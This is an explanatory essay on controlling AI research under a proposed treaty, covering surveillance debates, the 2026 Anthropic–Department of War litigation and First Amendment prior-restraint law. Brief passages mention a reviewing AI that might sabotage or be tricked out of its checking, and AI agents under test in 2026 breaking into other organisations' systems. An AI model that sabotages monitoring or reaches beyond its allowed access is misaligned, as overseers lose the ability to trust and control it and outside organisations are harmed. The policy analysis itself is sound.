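If algorithmic progress fell in proportion to effort, then with a tenth of the effort the treaty's chip limit would take ten times as long to shrink to one gaming card. That would be almost 50 years instead of about five if algorithms now improve threefold a year, or about 13 years instead of 15 months at Barnett's highest estimate of the rate. Progress might not fall that much, since the people who carried on could be the most able, or could have AI systems to help them. But they could no longer read each other's papers, which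 should slow them further.

This argument supports modest controls better than intrusive ones. The fall in research effort would come mainly from the law, the loss of funding and ordinary people's reluctance to commit crimes. Governments could achieve much of it with a clear prohibition, whistleblower channels and occasional prosecutions. Searches of private communications would target the few who carried on. Those few might matter enormously, but governments should not credit surveillance with reductions that the ban would achieve without it.

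### Letting machines do the watching

Automated review is meant to allow inspection without intrusion. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. In a typical report, it might flag a piece of code as implementing a novel training algorithm, without disclosing the algorithm. Scher considers this one of the best ways to monitor declared organisations, and it would be much better for their staff than having officials read everything.

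However, inspectors would need to know that the reviewing system had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was competent to judge. Scher adds that the AI itself might try to sabotage the checking. A human would also eventually have to follow up on any flag by looking at the code, so a company's researchers would keep their privacy only if false alarms were rare. False alarms may not be rare, because even experts find it hard to decide whether an algorithm is new and whether it matters.

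The other hope is that AI systems will take over the research and become the main thing to monitor. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. In mid-2026 he still thought humans were important to the research, but he expected AI to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty came into force.

Automating research would partly replace human researchers and weaken the controls on them. A project that now needs rare experts and compute would need only compute and a capable model, so tracking a few thousand experts would no longer show who could do the work. Barnett accepts that limits on human researchers would then be far less effective. Smaller models are harder to find than people because they can run on consumer hardware and anyone can copy them.

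Monitoring AI systems also intrudes on people's privacy. To catch models doing forbidden research, Scher would have classifiers examine everything sent to monitored models and everything they produce, including users' prompts. A system built to police AI research would therefore scan people's questions about illness, divorce or political campaigns. AI companies already scan for misuse, but under the treaty inspectors would want proof that the scanning covered everybody. Restricting chips to approved models instead would expose less of what users write, but Scher notes that the nearest precedent, the locks meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

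### The small project that nobody reports

All these measures work poorly against a small group working in secret. A competent intelligence agency would probably notice if a government recruited dozens of leading researchers at once, but Scher and colleagues admit that an alternative approach to AI might take only a few researchers and common hardware. A project with one member has no potential whistleblower, and its computer may use no more electricity than a keen gamer's.

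Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and offers a partial answer. Inspectors could review the code for large training runs on monitored chips and block new methods, so a secret team that found a better algorithm couldn't use it at scale. This check is among the least intrusive in the catalogue for individuals because it applies to big data centres. It should work well as long as dangerous training needs those centres. If a gaming card were enough for such training, the secret team could do it without submitting any code for review.

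A government that wanted to stop every such project would need to watch far more than the AI profession. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for doing so in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve joint problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He does not claim to have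 shown that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers whether the American government could have kept the method secret by banning nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities would have closed their physics departments, and the excluded physicists would have tried to guess the secret. Some would have succeeded, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Bostrom therefore regards censorship as at best a stopgap, though he favours avoiding some especially dangerous lines of research.

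If secrecy fails and the materials are widely available, Bostrom argues, only surveillance can stop the rare person who wants mass destruction and does not fear punishment. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings and pass suspicious ones to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Since such a system would take years to build and a discovery might spread in days, he considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He reaches no overall verdict, and acknowledges that building it in advance could make oppression more likely and that surveillance could protect despots from revolt and push people to conform.

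Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if training is cheap and one person's model could devastate civilisation despite everyone else's defences, including better AI in other hands. If a model could do that, monitoring a few thousand researchers would not be enough, and if it could not, the argument would give no reason to monitor everybody. Either way, the argument gives little support to the middle course that Scher and colleagues hope for.

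In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose persecution in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade Earth. Bostrom pays little attention to where would-be destroyers come from, and Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of them. He also thinks the urn is too crude a model, because technologies build on one another and researchers could map which paths lead to danger before anyone follows them that far.

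Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies rather than criticisms, and a novel is weak evidence for how often persecution produces mass murderers. Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because even one could be enough. Doubling the number should then raise the risk by a similarly modest amount, which a working surveillance system could easily outweigh. The objection is stronger against a system that works badly, which would radicalise people and still miss some of them. Mapping dangerous technologies so that officials know what to restrict would intrude on nobody directly, but other people could use the map to learn what to build.

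### The danger of repression

Scher warns that, without proper safeguards, bad actors could use his measures for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or wider surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian could abuse parts of their treaty, including the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is much worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligent AI with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

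That reply will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but an assessment that two of the same researchers made six months earlier weakens it. Barnett and Scher compared several possible futures and rated the risk of a lasting bad political order, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both an international halt and light regulation. They rated it high only under an American government race for dominance. They expect light regulation to be unstable, which could explain why the reply differs from these ratings, but the ratings themselves give a halt no advantage over light regulation on this risk.

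International control would not protect every researcher either. Under the draft, a researcher's home country may oversee interviews with foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could stop an inspector from bullying the researcher, but the researcher would be unlikely to report a secret project run by that official's government. The draft offers anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but a government that keeps track of its AI researchers is well placed to stop them from leaving.

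## The case against controlling knowledge and people at all

Many defenders of free expression and open research would object to controls on research and researchers no matter how carefully governments designed them. They argue that such controls violate rights, that they fail because ideas spread, that they concentrate power, and that governments will use them against critics. These are separate arguments, so the objection about rights would still hold even if the controls worked well.

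### Speech and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, challenged export rules on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish in American courts that code is speech. In June 2026, it argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns, because people need good software tools to exercise their freedom of expression.

That last step is hard to justify, because if access to a useful tool were itself protected expression, almost any rule that kept software off the market would restrict speech. The argument is much stronger against the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. That treaty would have states stop people from teaching and publishing prohibited research, and both activities are speech on any definition.

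EFF also worries about surveillance. In March 2026 it pointed out that the US Department of Defense buys data on people's locations, social media and web browsing, and that AI can combine these records. An agency could infer someone's religion, for example, if they visited a mosque's website, followed its accounts and were near the building during services. EFF adds that people with unpopular views stay silent when they fear such scrutiny. EFF was writing about surveillance in general, but an agency searching for a secret AI project would want much the same data, mostly about people with no connection to AI.

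EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules respond to real dangers, treat companies alike and burden people no more than necessary. The long-standing opposition it describes applies to limits on publishing non-classified software, which leaves room for some official secrets. EFF would therefore disagree with a careful advocate of research controls mostly about whether the danger is real enough.

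### Whether ideas can be contained

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that restriction fails. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They call policies that limit who can get powerful AI "nonproliferation", and prefer "resilience", preparing society to withstand and recover from harm when people who would misuse AI obtain it. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

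Scher and colleagues would respond to cheaper training by restricting research as well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to stop relying on restriction. The choice between them depends largely on how much harm a society could withstand while its defences caught up.

EFF applies a similar argument to Mythos, a group of Anthropic models that the US government put under export controls in June 2026. It says that competitors were already closing the gap, so nothing about Mythos justified exceptional treatment. It also cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts complained that the restrictions kept defenders from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers found them. The experts' complaint is a good one, but the point about competitors shows only that controlling one firm achieves little. A dangerous ability would be more dangerous if several firms could supply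 it.

A control can still be useful if ideas leak. If a ban cut research effort as sharply as Scher guesses, it could delay progress by years, even if every idea eventually got out. To rebut this, the critics have to show that ideas would spread before anyone could use the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect society to need much extra time, because they think AI will spread slowly anyway. But a sudden discovery of the kind Byrnes predicts would leave much less time for resilience measures to work.

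### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, defends open AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that if AI becomes too powerful for the public to have, the few with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and people who want power will try hard to join them. A licensing system meant to prevent catastrophe could therefore create a small group that nobody else can check. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the practical worry that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw affects them all.

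Openness spreads power less than this argument implies while frontier models remain so expensive to train. Anyone can read the research, but few can act on it unless a company gives away its model weights. If a gaming graphics card were enough to train a frontier model, publishing research freely would put the technology in everyone's hands. Howard's argument would then be strongest, but Bostrom's fear of a single destructive person would also be most serious.

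Scher and colleagues expect power to be even more concentrated without a halt. But enforcing a halt by controlling research would give intelligence agencies new powers over scientists, and the critics doubt the agencies would use those powers only against dangerous projects.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested whether the American government would use security powers against a critic in the AI industry. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

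According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

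Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing the measures challenged in her court. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Under the First Amendment test Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this. The department wrote in its memorandum that the risk had risen mainly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had existed for two years, during which the department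 granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Lin also held that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took a different view in the challenge under the other statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

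The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter.

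The courts also disagreed about speech. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, rather than for its views on AI policy. The majority also rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to contest them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat.

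Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had identified the legal difficulty in March. Refusing to take part in something is not automatically speech, so punishing the refusal does not necessarily punish speech. But the article treated the officials' attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "woke" politics as close to an admission that they objected to what the company said. Lin's reading of the motive seems more convincing for the ban on all business with defence contractors, since the department could have chosen another supplier if it found the contract unacceptable.

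The litigation is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to predict from.

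The dispute supports the critics' case. A federal judge found that officials had used national security powers to punish an AI company for criticising them, and 38 people who work in AI, the sort of people research controls would cover, told her that the measures discouraged professional debate. However, the case concerned government purchasing, and a higher court found a legitimate reason for a related measure. EFF sees the June export order as part of the same campaign but accepts that it may simply have been a misguided security measure.

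Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after suing, with expert lawyers and allies from across the political spectrum. EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute, for example, later joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). A doctoral student who lost permission to do research would have far fewer resources. The broader statute also gave officials more discretion than the narrower one, and a treaty that let an international body keep revising what research it prohibits could create the same problem.

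### An unpublished framework for reviewing models

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing certain advanced models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials described the framework only in general terms, without publishing its text, naming the participating companies or giving its legal basis. The group requested the records on 7 August and sued four federal bodies for disclosure on 1 September, but it did not ask the court to strike the framework down.

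The White House replied that some of the testing involves classified information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson added that it would not "broadcast" everything unclassified either. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says the records total 60 pages and include a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal discussions.

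Protect Democracy supports rigorous safety testing but objects that the executive is choosing which companies may release models, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. While the text is secret, outsiders cannot confirm this claim or confirm that companies are free to refuse. Details of how to attack a computer system may need to stay secret, but that hardly justifies withholding the rules on who takes part and how a company can contest a decision. If officials reviewed research papers this way, an author would not know which standard the paper had failed.

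### Harms that cannot be undone

Supporters of research controls can answer that the critics rely too much on repairing harm after it happens. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud, and a software company can fix a flaw, but nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a government that wrongly withholds a paper can release it later. This argument is strong for a discovery that would let one person kill millions, but weaker for most algorithmic research, where the danger is uncertain and delay also harms patients, defenders and scientists.

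A country can censor some dangerous technical information and remain a democracy. The United States does so under the Invention Secrecy Act and under a law that treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, works them out. But few people need to know how to build a warhead, whereas a better AI training method could help with medical scans and weather forecasts as well as dangerous AI, so these precedents support a narrow exception more than control of a whole field.

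The critics would rather limit the damage from AI misuse than restrict people's access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, good AI tools for defenders, and defences at the points that attackers target, such as email systems and vulnerable software. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead of model development. EFF asks for limited rules that apply equally to every company, and Protect Democracy asks for safety tests under published rules. None of these measures would require officials to approve research papers or keep lists of researchers, but they might not prevent a catastrophe caused by a single successful attack.

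Supporters of chip controls, supporters of research controls and opponents of both disagree about how dangerous cheap AI would be and what a free society can safely do. They dispute whether free speech law would permit a ban on publishing AI research at all, and whether officials could vet researchers fairly, given that Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting and still lost the department's trust after a public argument. Another question is whether a government could confine monitoring to the few people doing dangerous work. Voters would also have to accept the controls, and would need some way to end them once the danger had passed.

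## Whether a government can ban the publication of AI research

American law makes it very hard for a government to stop a publication in advance. The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech or the press, and courts are more suspicious of these advance bans, known as prior restraints, than of almost any other limit on speech. They recognise a narrow exception for national security, and in 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A ban on publishing AI research would have to fit the same exception.

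### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota*, concerned a Minneapolis scandal sheet called the *Saturday Press*. In 1927 the paper attacked the city's police chief for stopping vendors from selling it, and the county attorney went to court to shut it down, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*. He used a state law that treated such newspapers as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1931 by five votes to four (MinnPost, 2016).

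In *Near v. Minnesota*, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority struck down a Minnesota law even though it let publishers defend themselves by proving that a story was true and printed for good reasons. By the same reasoning, a government could not make a ban on AI papers constitutional by letting authors prove that their results were correct and their intentions good.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Near* that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing when troopships would sail or where soldiers were. An enemy who reads a sailing date can sink the ship within days, without having to discover or build anything.

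Forty years later the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of how the United States made decisions about Vietnam. In a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. The justices in the majority wrote separate opinions and disagreed about what would have met that burden.

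Hugo Black and William Douglas thought no court could ever forbid a newspaper to print news. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He complained that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. He left open whether a court could, even in peacetime, suppress information that would set off a nuclear war.

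Lawyers now treat a sentence from Potter Stewart's opinion as the test. He agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only Byron White joined the opinion.

White added two points that matter for AI. Congress had passed no law authorising an injunction (here, a court order not to publish), and he might have thought differently if it had. He also said he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions for publishing certain secrets, even where the facts did not justify stopping publication in advance.

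### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked officials to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. The trial judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication and explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

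Warren did not think the article would help anybody build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, which could keep a medium-sized country from wasting time on dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test. To show how much one idea can matter, he described a French team in the late 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

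In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds. The papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorised an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one against The Progressive. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy.

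His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the mistake, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Warren concluded that he could have stopped the article even without a statute, because it met Stewart's test. He applied that test generously. He found the harm immediate because publication would speed up other countries' weapons programmes, although those countries would still have had to build the industry he described. He also wrote that a ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", although Brennan had refused to accept claims that publication "could" cause harm.

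The magazine's defenders argued that the information was already public. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a more revealing government document had been on open library shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until May 1978. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had disclosed at least one of the disputed ideas. Warren answered that some facts were public but no public source described the American design correctly.

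No higher court ruled on the dispute. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter about the hydrogen bomb from Charles Hansen, an amateur. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry of 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "dismissed". *The Progressive*, which had been barred from publishing its article for more than six months, then printed it unchanged.

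Warren's opinion therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other courts can follow or ignore. Seeking such an order can also expose the information it is meant to protect. The Progressive complained that the government's attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained, because the two sides had to argue over what was secret.

### Three systems for keeping research secret

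The strictest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment anyone works them out. The act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless officials have released it. Anyone who discloses this data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign country breaks the law, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure.

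Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the act as a model for AI. They note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely reported cases of a terrorist group having one. Secrecy may have helped, but so did the difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium, and Mark and Scher accept that secrecy's effect may be indirect. If a secret algorithm could run on a workstation, no comparable physical barrier would stop someone who learned it from using it.

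Courts have also had very few chances to test the act. Prosecutors rarely bring cases over leaked nuclear data, and when they do, they often use the Espionage Act instead. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret it wants to protect. *The Progressive* is the only case in which a court directly considered how the nuclear rule fits with the First Amendment.

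Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office must withhold both publication and the patent if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not reveal the invention while the secrecy order lasts, and agencies can keep renewing the order. A patent official quoted in Inventors Digest could not recall the office ever declining an agency's recommendation.

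The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which uses patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as in 2023, but none on private inventors. From 2020 to 2024, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, about one in nine. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of the system, gives later figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 on private inventors in 2025.

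Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for, so the Federation of American Scientists says the government is mostly silencing itself. Private inventors have a stronger complaint. They can ask for compensation, but Financial Advisor reports that the process takes years and almost never pays out. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any invention released from secrecy that year had later received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

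The orders on private inventors look like prior restraints, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court on that ground. Their long use is therefore weak evidence that they are constitutional. The system also depends on inventors applying for patents, so the patent office has nothing to withhold when someone posts a discovery online instead.

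The third system was voluntary review of research on cryptography, the science of codes. Academic research in the field grew quickly in the 1970s, and the National Security Agency feared that open publication would damage the agency's work. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse.

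Voluntary review did not settle the conflict over cryptography. In the 1990s the government was still using export licensing rules to limit what researchers could publish about encryption, and EFF challenged those rules in court. Voluntary review of AI papers would raise few First Amendment problems as long as authors were free to refuse, but it would not stop an author who disagreed with the reviewers from publishing.

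Voluntary secrecy has worked at least once, among physicists who feared a German atomic bomb. Mark and Scher describe how, in 1940, scientists reportedly led by Leo Szilard withheld papers that could have helped Germany. One paper showed that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a reactor's chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Unlike Szilard's small group, which had a common enemy, AI researchers number in the thousands, and many of them work for competing companies or don't believe their work is dangerous.

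### What a court would want to see

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to "classic" prior restraints, meaning direct bans on publication. Classification alone would not stop a private author from publishing. The Pentagon Papers, for example, were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research but might protect commercial research somewhat less.

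The government would therefore have to satisfy Stewart's test, and Mark and Scher, who want "hard evidence", doubt that arguments about future AI would do so. In 1979 everyone knew that hydrogen bombs worked and could destroy a city. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. Their doubt is a significant concession, since both favour legal limits on dangerous AI and Scher helped draft the treaty that would restrict research.

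Hard evidence would probably have to cover every step by which publishing the paper would lead to damage. Government scientists could reproduce the method, train a system with it in a secure laboratory and test what the system could do. They would also need to show that other people could repeat the work from the paper alone, and that existing defences would not stop them. A theoretical argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous would leave most of this unproved.

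### A paper that could go online on Friday

Suppose an independent researcher with no government funding or security clearance has found an algorithm that learns far more efficiently than any published method. She has tested it only on small models, but she estimates that someone could use it to train general AI on one workstation in three months. She plans to post her paper on Friday, and on Wednesday a friend warns the government.

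White observed in 1971 that publication normally happens before the government has a chance to object. *The Progressive* sent its article to officials before publishing it, but most authors would not. If the government had two days' notice, its lawyers could ask a judge to block publication temporarily while they prepared their evidence.

The government would argue that the matter is urgent because the paper cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. The researcher would reply that nobody can be harmed until somebody has spent three months training a system and then misused it. She would probably win this point under Brennan's approach, since three months leaves time to warn the public and prepare defences. The government would have the stronger argument under Warren's approach, because he accepted a much slower chain of events, in which another country first had to build a weapons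 industry.

The government would find it harder to show that harm is certain. Even if the small tests are sound, many training methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Suppose experts put the chance that the algorithm works as claimed at 80%. If it does, they see a 70% chance that somebody will use it to build a dangerous system, and a 50% chance that defences will then fail. The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. A government would be reckless to ignore that risk, but it falls far short of Stewart's requirement that publication would "surely" cause harm.

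Those figures are invented, but they show how differently the two judges' approaches treat a terrible but uncertain harm. Warren's disparity of risk compares the harm from each possible mistake, so a 28% chance of killing millions could easily justify an order silencing one author. Stewart's test requires near certainty however large the harm is, so a judge who took it literally would refuse the order.

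The government also has to show that the order would achieve something. Other researchers may be close to the same idea, especially if testing it takes only a workstation. If three teams working independently each have a 40% chance of finding it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%, so the order would probably gain less than a year. Warren thought that even a limited delay could be very valuable, and the German mistake over graphite supports him. But the lawsuit could shorten the delay, because every other researcher could learn from it that the method seemed to work. In 1979 the government's secrecy prompted amateurs to try to prove they could work out the bomb for themselves.

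An American order could bind the researcher, but it would be much harder to enforce against a co-author in another country who already had the draft. It would also protect very little if someone abroad had already published the AI paper's central idea. A similar issue arose in the hydrogen bomb case. In April 1979 a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory sent Hans Bethe, a physicist who had supported the government in court, documents about disclosures that the Soviet physicist L. I. Rudakov had made in 1976. In the letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2002), the scientist wrote that the documents bore "directly and importantly" on the case.

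The government's best case would be narrow. It would ask the judge to block publication of only the technical steps, as it did with Morland's article, and leave the researcher free to announce her discovery and argue about policy. It would seek a few weeks to test the algorithm in a secure laboratory, and promise to drop the case if the method failed. Its lawyers would stress that millions of people own a computer, whereas in 1979 Warren could take some comfort that few countries had the industry to build a hydrogen bomb.

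The researcher would answer that she made the discovery herself and took no secret from anyone. Delay would also harm patients and others who could benefit from the algorithm. Warren's point about public debate fits her case badly, because other scientists need the technical details to check her claims and develop protections. A temporary order could last far longer than a judge first intends, as one did in 1979. If officials could stop her paper because of untested predictions, they could stop many harmless papers too.

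Under current law, she would probably defeat a long-term injunction. The government has no AI statute like the Atomic Energy Act, and on Wednesday it would have no proof that the algorithm works. It might still get a short temporary order from a judge who found Warren's reasoning persuasive, especially if respected scientists swore that the danger was real. If the laboratory test then produced a dangerous system in three months on one workstation, the government's case would be much stronger, and some judges would find it stronger than the one Warren accepted.

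Congress could also make publication a crime instead of trying to block it in advance. White's opinion suggests that a conviction might survive where an injunction would not. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* to defend limits on releasing models. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to two listed terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that either was about to attack. The case would be weaker support for punishing a paper, because the group planned to help particular organisations, while a researcher would be writing for everybody.

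Punishment after publication would come too late if the paper were as dangerous as the government feared. It would be useful for deterring other authors, but a vague law would also deter many of them from publishing harmless work. Prosecutors would also have to discuss the algorithm in court, with the same risk of disclosure that makes nuclear cases rare.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 change the evidence

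In 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The government's evidence is therefore stronger than it was when Mark and Scher wrote, because harm from AI is no longer purely hypothetical. A judge would probably be more willing to believe experts who warned that a capable system could do damage its developers did not intend.

But the incidents would support only part of the case against the researcher. They involved systems from large companies with huge amounts of compute, so they don't show that her algorithm works on a workstation. They also don't show that publishing it would cause a catastrophe. Organisations can usually recover from a break-in, while Stewart's test requires irreparable damage to the nation or its people. If an incident killed many people and investigators traced it to a published training method, that would be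 much closer to the proof a court would want.

The incidents may matter more to legislators. White objected in 1971 that the government was seeking an injunction without a law from Congress "based on its own investigations and findings". Congress could investigate what happened in 2026, record its conclusions and require review before anyone publishes a small, defined class of training methods. A court would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional, and the government would still need evidence about the particular paper. But the government would no longer be asking a judge to create the restriction within a few days in an emergency.

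## Whether source code and model weights are protected speech

Along with a paper, a researcher might post a working program or the weights of a model she trained with it. The paper is plainly speech, but the program is a harder case because a computer can run it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software, so the law comes mostly from the federal appeals courts, which cover separate regions and sometimes disagree.

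### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an algorithm called Snuffle and needed a licence under the encryption export rules to publish it. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper that described it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). EFF challenged the rules on Bernstein's behalf, and a trial judge held that both the program and the paper were speech.

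In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed with the trial judge that the source code was protected speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, and use it to state hypotheses precisely and check each other's work. The trial judge had also protected object code, the machine language into which a computer translates source code before running it. The Ninth Circuit gave no opinion on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas, so Mark and Scher are wrong that the court found it unprotected.

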